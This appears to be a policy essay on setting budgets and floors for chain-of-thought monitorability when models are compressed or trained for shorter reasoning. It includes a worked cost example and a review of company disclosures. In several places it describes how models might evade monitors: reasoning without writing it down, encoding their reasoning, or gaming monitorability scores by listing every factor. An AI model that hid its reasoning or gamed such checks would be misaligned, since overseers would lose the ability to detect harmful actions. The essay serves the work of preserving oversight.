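A floor makes the most sense where a safety argument depends on the measure. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) outlines a two-part argument of this kind. The developer shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that could lead to one. If either part fails, the whole argument fails, however much the developer saves on serving. A reward for shorter reasoning could weaken both parts, because the model might learn to do more without writing and to leave out what the monitor looks for.

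The first part would need to set a maximum, rather than a minimum, on how difficult a task the model can complete without writing anything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all the leading companies to publish how this ability grows as their models' perplexity improves.

In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that, for the sake of accountability, advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. Taken strictly, this argument favors a floor on interpretability. A floor is also harder to bargain away when a release is late, and an outside auditor can check it easily.

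The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers use monitorability scores to guide their choice of algorithms, data and architectures. For example, they might reject a change that slightly improves capability but makes the reasoning much less legible. But the brief qualifies several recommendations with "all else equal" and accepts that other considerations may override them.

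A price rewards every improvement, while a floor of 93 percent gives the developer no reason to do better than 93. The floor also treats catch rates of 92.9 and 93.1 percent as completely different, although few tests could tell them apart. But to set a price, someone has to decide what a missed case costs, which is very hard if the main concern is a rare disaster. It seems sensible to combine the two, with a floor for the few measures that a safety argument depends on and a price for everything above it.

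### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A company spends $100 million a year serving a model and expects about 1,000 harmful actions a year. Its monitor catches 95 percent of them, and the company requires it to catch at least 93 percent. Quantizing the model to 4 bits would cut the serving cost by 40 percent, but the existing monitor would then catch only 88 percent of harmful actions. The false-alarm rate is the same for every option.

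| Option | Yearly saving | Catch rate | Harmful actions missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | $0 | 95% | 50 |
| Accept the loss | $40 million | 88% | 120 |
| Refit the monitor | $39 million | 92% | 80 |
| Compress only to 8 bits | $25 million | 94% | 60 |
| Keep the old monitor and add a second | $34 million | 94% | 60 |

Accepting the loss would more than double the number of missed actions. Refitting costs little and removes 40 of the 70 extra misses, but the result is still below the floor. Either compressing less or adding a second monitor would meet the floor, but the company would keep $9 million more with the second monitor.

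A second monitor is useful to the extent that it catches harmful actions the first one misses. If it catches 80 percent of all harmful actions and its misses are unrelated to the first monitor's, it would catch 80 percent of the 120 actions that the first one misses. But two monitors will often miss the same difficult cases, so the table is based on the second catching only half of the 120. Together, the monitors could also wrongly flag almost 2 percent of harmless actions if each flags 1 percent, so the company would have to make both thresholds stricter. If the company refitted the first monitor before adding the second, the second would need to catch only 10 of the remaining 80 misses to reach the floor, and a cheaper one might be enough.

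With a price instead of a floor, the company would choose the option with the highest value of

saving − V × (extra actions missed)

where V is the cost it assigns to one missed action. Accepting the loss is worth $40 million − 70V and refitting is worth $39 million − 30V, so refitting is better once V exceeds $25,000. Comparing the other options in the same way gives these ranges:

| Cost assigned to one missed action | Best option |
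|---|---|
| Less than $25,000 | Accept the loss |
| $25,000 to $250,000 | Refit the monitor |
| $250,000 to $3.4 million | Add a second monitor |
| More than $3.4 million | Keep the original model |

If one missed action in 100,000 led to $10 billion of harm, V would be $100,000 and the company should refit. At one in 10,000, V would be $1 million and the company should add the second monitor. Hardly anyone could claim to know that probability to within a factor of ten. Setting a floor avoids the calculation, but someone still has to choose its level, which here is 93 percent.

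Compressing less is not the best option at any price, because the second monitor reaches the same catch rate for less money. But the second monitor restores only the catch rate. Judging by Duan's experiment, an 8-bit model would also preserve far more of the features that investigators might want to examine after an incident. A company that cares about those features has to include their value in the budget.

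The company also has to decide beforehand how to treat sampling error. If it measures a catch rate of 94 percent on 430 independent cases, the true rate could easily be about 92 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is above 93 percent, it would need about 1,530 cases with the same result:

n = 1.645² × 0.94 × 0.06 / 0.01² ≈ 1,530

Developers can realistically spend compute on extra monitoring, and OpenAI already does. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost".

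If the efficiency change were a length reward, the company could also use the recovery training that Anwar and colleagues tested. Its reward uses neither labels nor a monitor, so the model doesn't learn directly from what a monitor catches. But Anwar and colleagues did not settle how well the gains last through further training, so the company would need to repeat the test after each later round.

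### The monitorability tax

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) calls the developer's overall cost of preserving monitorability the "monitorability tax". In the example, the second monitor costs the company $6 million a year more than accepting the loss would, or 15 percent of the saving.

Delaney and colleagues are mainly concerned with future models that might reason without using human language, for which the tax could be much larger. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a commentary by one of the paper's co-authors, describes an informal poll of people who work on technical AI safety. Their median estimate was that unreadable reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time developers reach artificial general intelligence, but the answers varied enormously. The co-author guesses that companies could not keep reasoning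 readable if the penalty were more than about threefold. These guesses are about systems that did not yet exist, so they give little help in setting a compression budget today.

The methods already in use or under study vary even more in how much they add to training. Balancing experts over the whole batch slowed training by less than 3 percent in the best version, which a developer could easily accept. Training with sparse weights takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, which is more than a developer could easily accept.

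Another way to pay is to replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues linked longer reasoning to better monitoring, so the smaller model might be easier to oversee at the same accuracy. A dense model with P parameters needs roughly 2P operations to write a token, so n tokens take about 2Pn. To use invented numbers again, suppose a model with 30 billion parameters needs 1,000 tokens to solve a problem and one with 10 billion needs 5,000. The ratio of their costs is

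(10 × 5,000) / (30 × 1,000) ≈ 1.67

The tax would therefore be 67 percent, and users would probably wait longer. If the smaller model needed only 3,000 tokens, there would be no computational tax.

The extra tokens are worth generating only if they contain something a monitor can use. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded a cheating model for writing more, the monitor caught only slightly more of the cheating. Before switching models, a developer should therefore compare the monitor's catch rates for the two models at equal accuracy.

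Competition makes it harder for a developer to accept any loss from keeping a model's reasoning readable. Delaney and colleagues describe a coordination problem in which every company might prefer readable reasoning, but each gives it up for fear that the others will. They suggest that a small loss might need only a voluntary agreement between companies, while a large one might need regulation or an international agreement.

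### What companies have committed to

OpenAI has committed not to directly optimize the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. In March 2026 it promised to report controllability alongside monitorability in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. It later added monitorability results to the cards of several older models and published much of its test data and code, although some of the tests rely on private data.

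It is unclear whether the first commitment covers length rewards, since they act on the length of the reasoning and not its content. The commitment doesn't apply to quantizing or pruning a finished model, because neither rewards or penalizes the reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's release shows what can happen without a floor. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor and called preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but it released the model anyway. It also reported that Astra was better aligned. In the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI repeats its commitment to maintaining monitorability and warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behavior. The passage names no level at which OpenAI would hold a model back. Astra is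 a new model, not a compressed copy of an old one, but a company could treat a loss from compression the same way.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose. They used five indicators:

- outside access to the chain of thought and to details of the architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
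- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behavior escapes the monitor
- how much a monitor improves when it can read the reasoning as well as the model's actions

All three companies fully disclosed the last indicator, which Davies and Bearman call uplift, and partly disclosed the other four. The companies define and measure these properties differently, so their results are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman conclude from the Astra release that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

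Neither the five indicators nor the recommendations in the Forum's brief specifically cover compression or load balancing, but two of the requested disclosures could reveal some of the damage. Davies and Bearman want faithfulness scores from before and after post-training, the stage in which developers usually apply length rewards. They also ask companies to describe important differences between the monitoring setup they tested and the one they use. Testing the monitor on the original model but serving a quantized one would presumably count as such a difference.

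Load balancing is less likely to appear in such reports. Davies and Bearman mostly chose indicators of monitorability itself rather than of what causes it to decline, partly because companies regard details of training as commercially sensitive. They also describe a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues to report "opaque serial depth", the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. This measure would help people compare architectures, but it couldn't detect damage from quantization, which rounds the weights without changing the number of steps.

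Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators embedded in the companies, or an independent verification organization, repeat their audit with more access than the public has. Such an auditor could ask to see the budget, the test results and any exceptions for each compressed model in use.

### Objections to a budget

One objection is that the measures are too immature to support a firm limit. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) acknowledges that its monitorability score rests on a vague idea, the "key influential factors" behind an answer. Schulz, in a comment on *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, points out that such scores can be too high or too low. A model that hides its reasoning in a code could get a good score, while one that gives nonsensical reasons for ordinary answers would get a poor score even if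 it still had to reason openly before it could do anything catastrophic.

A budget can avoid some of this vagueness by limiting how far the catch rate for specific harmful actions may fall, because measuring that rate doesn't require a theory of faithfulness. Comparing two versions of a model on the same test also cancels some of the test's errors. But the comparison misses any kind of evasion that the test can't detect in either version, so meeting the budget would show only that known forms of oversight had not become much worse.

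Developers can't avoid the problem by relying on capability scores instead. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that monitorability sometimes improves early in reinforcement learning without anyone aiming for it, but that this depends strongly on the training data.

The tests also cost money, but not much compared with serving a popular model. All the experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* took about 5,000 hours on AI chips, or about $15,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Producing realistic harmful cases and having people check them would probably cost a large company more than the computing.

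A second worry is that a target encourages gaming. The same paper notes that a model could get a perfect score by listing every possible factor as influential. Davies and Bearman try to limit gaming by asking for several complementary indicators and letting companies choose their tests. A developer working to a budget has less freedom to choose, because it has to run the same test before and after the change. It can still withhold the test cases from the team that does the compression, replace them regularly and run each new set on both models. Counting false alarms also helps, since a model that lists every factor would produce many. These precautions make gaming harder but can't rule it out if the people who choose the test also benefit from the saving.

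The objection that interpretability doesn't yet matter enough in safety decisions to justify losing any efficiency is stronger for some tools than for others. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases and has so far relied on chains of thought to achieve it. It also uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. A company that relies on a tool in this way would be inconsistent if it set no limit on how much compression could weaken that tool. There is much less reason to set a limit for sparse autoencoders, which developers still use mainly in experiments, or for expert specialization, which hardly anyone uses for oversight. For those, it may be enough to record the loss and avoid it when that is easy.

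A developer can use uplift to test how much weight written reasoning deserves. If a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions when it reads the reasoning and 80 percent when it sees only the actions, losing the reasoning would lower the catch rate by up to 15 points. If it catches 94 percent from the actions alone, the developer has little reason to prioritize readable reasoning on those tasks. Davies and Bearman likewise recommend that developers reconsider the priority of preserving chains of thought if uplift shrinks. They point out, however, that uplift can shrink either because monitors have become better at judging actions or because the reasoning has become too poor to help. A developer should therefore check both catch rates before giving readable reasoning a lower priority, since the low uplift may itself be a result of damage to the reasoning.
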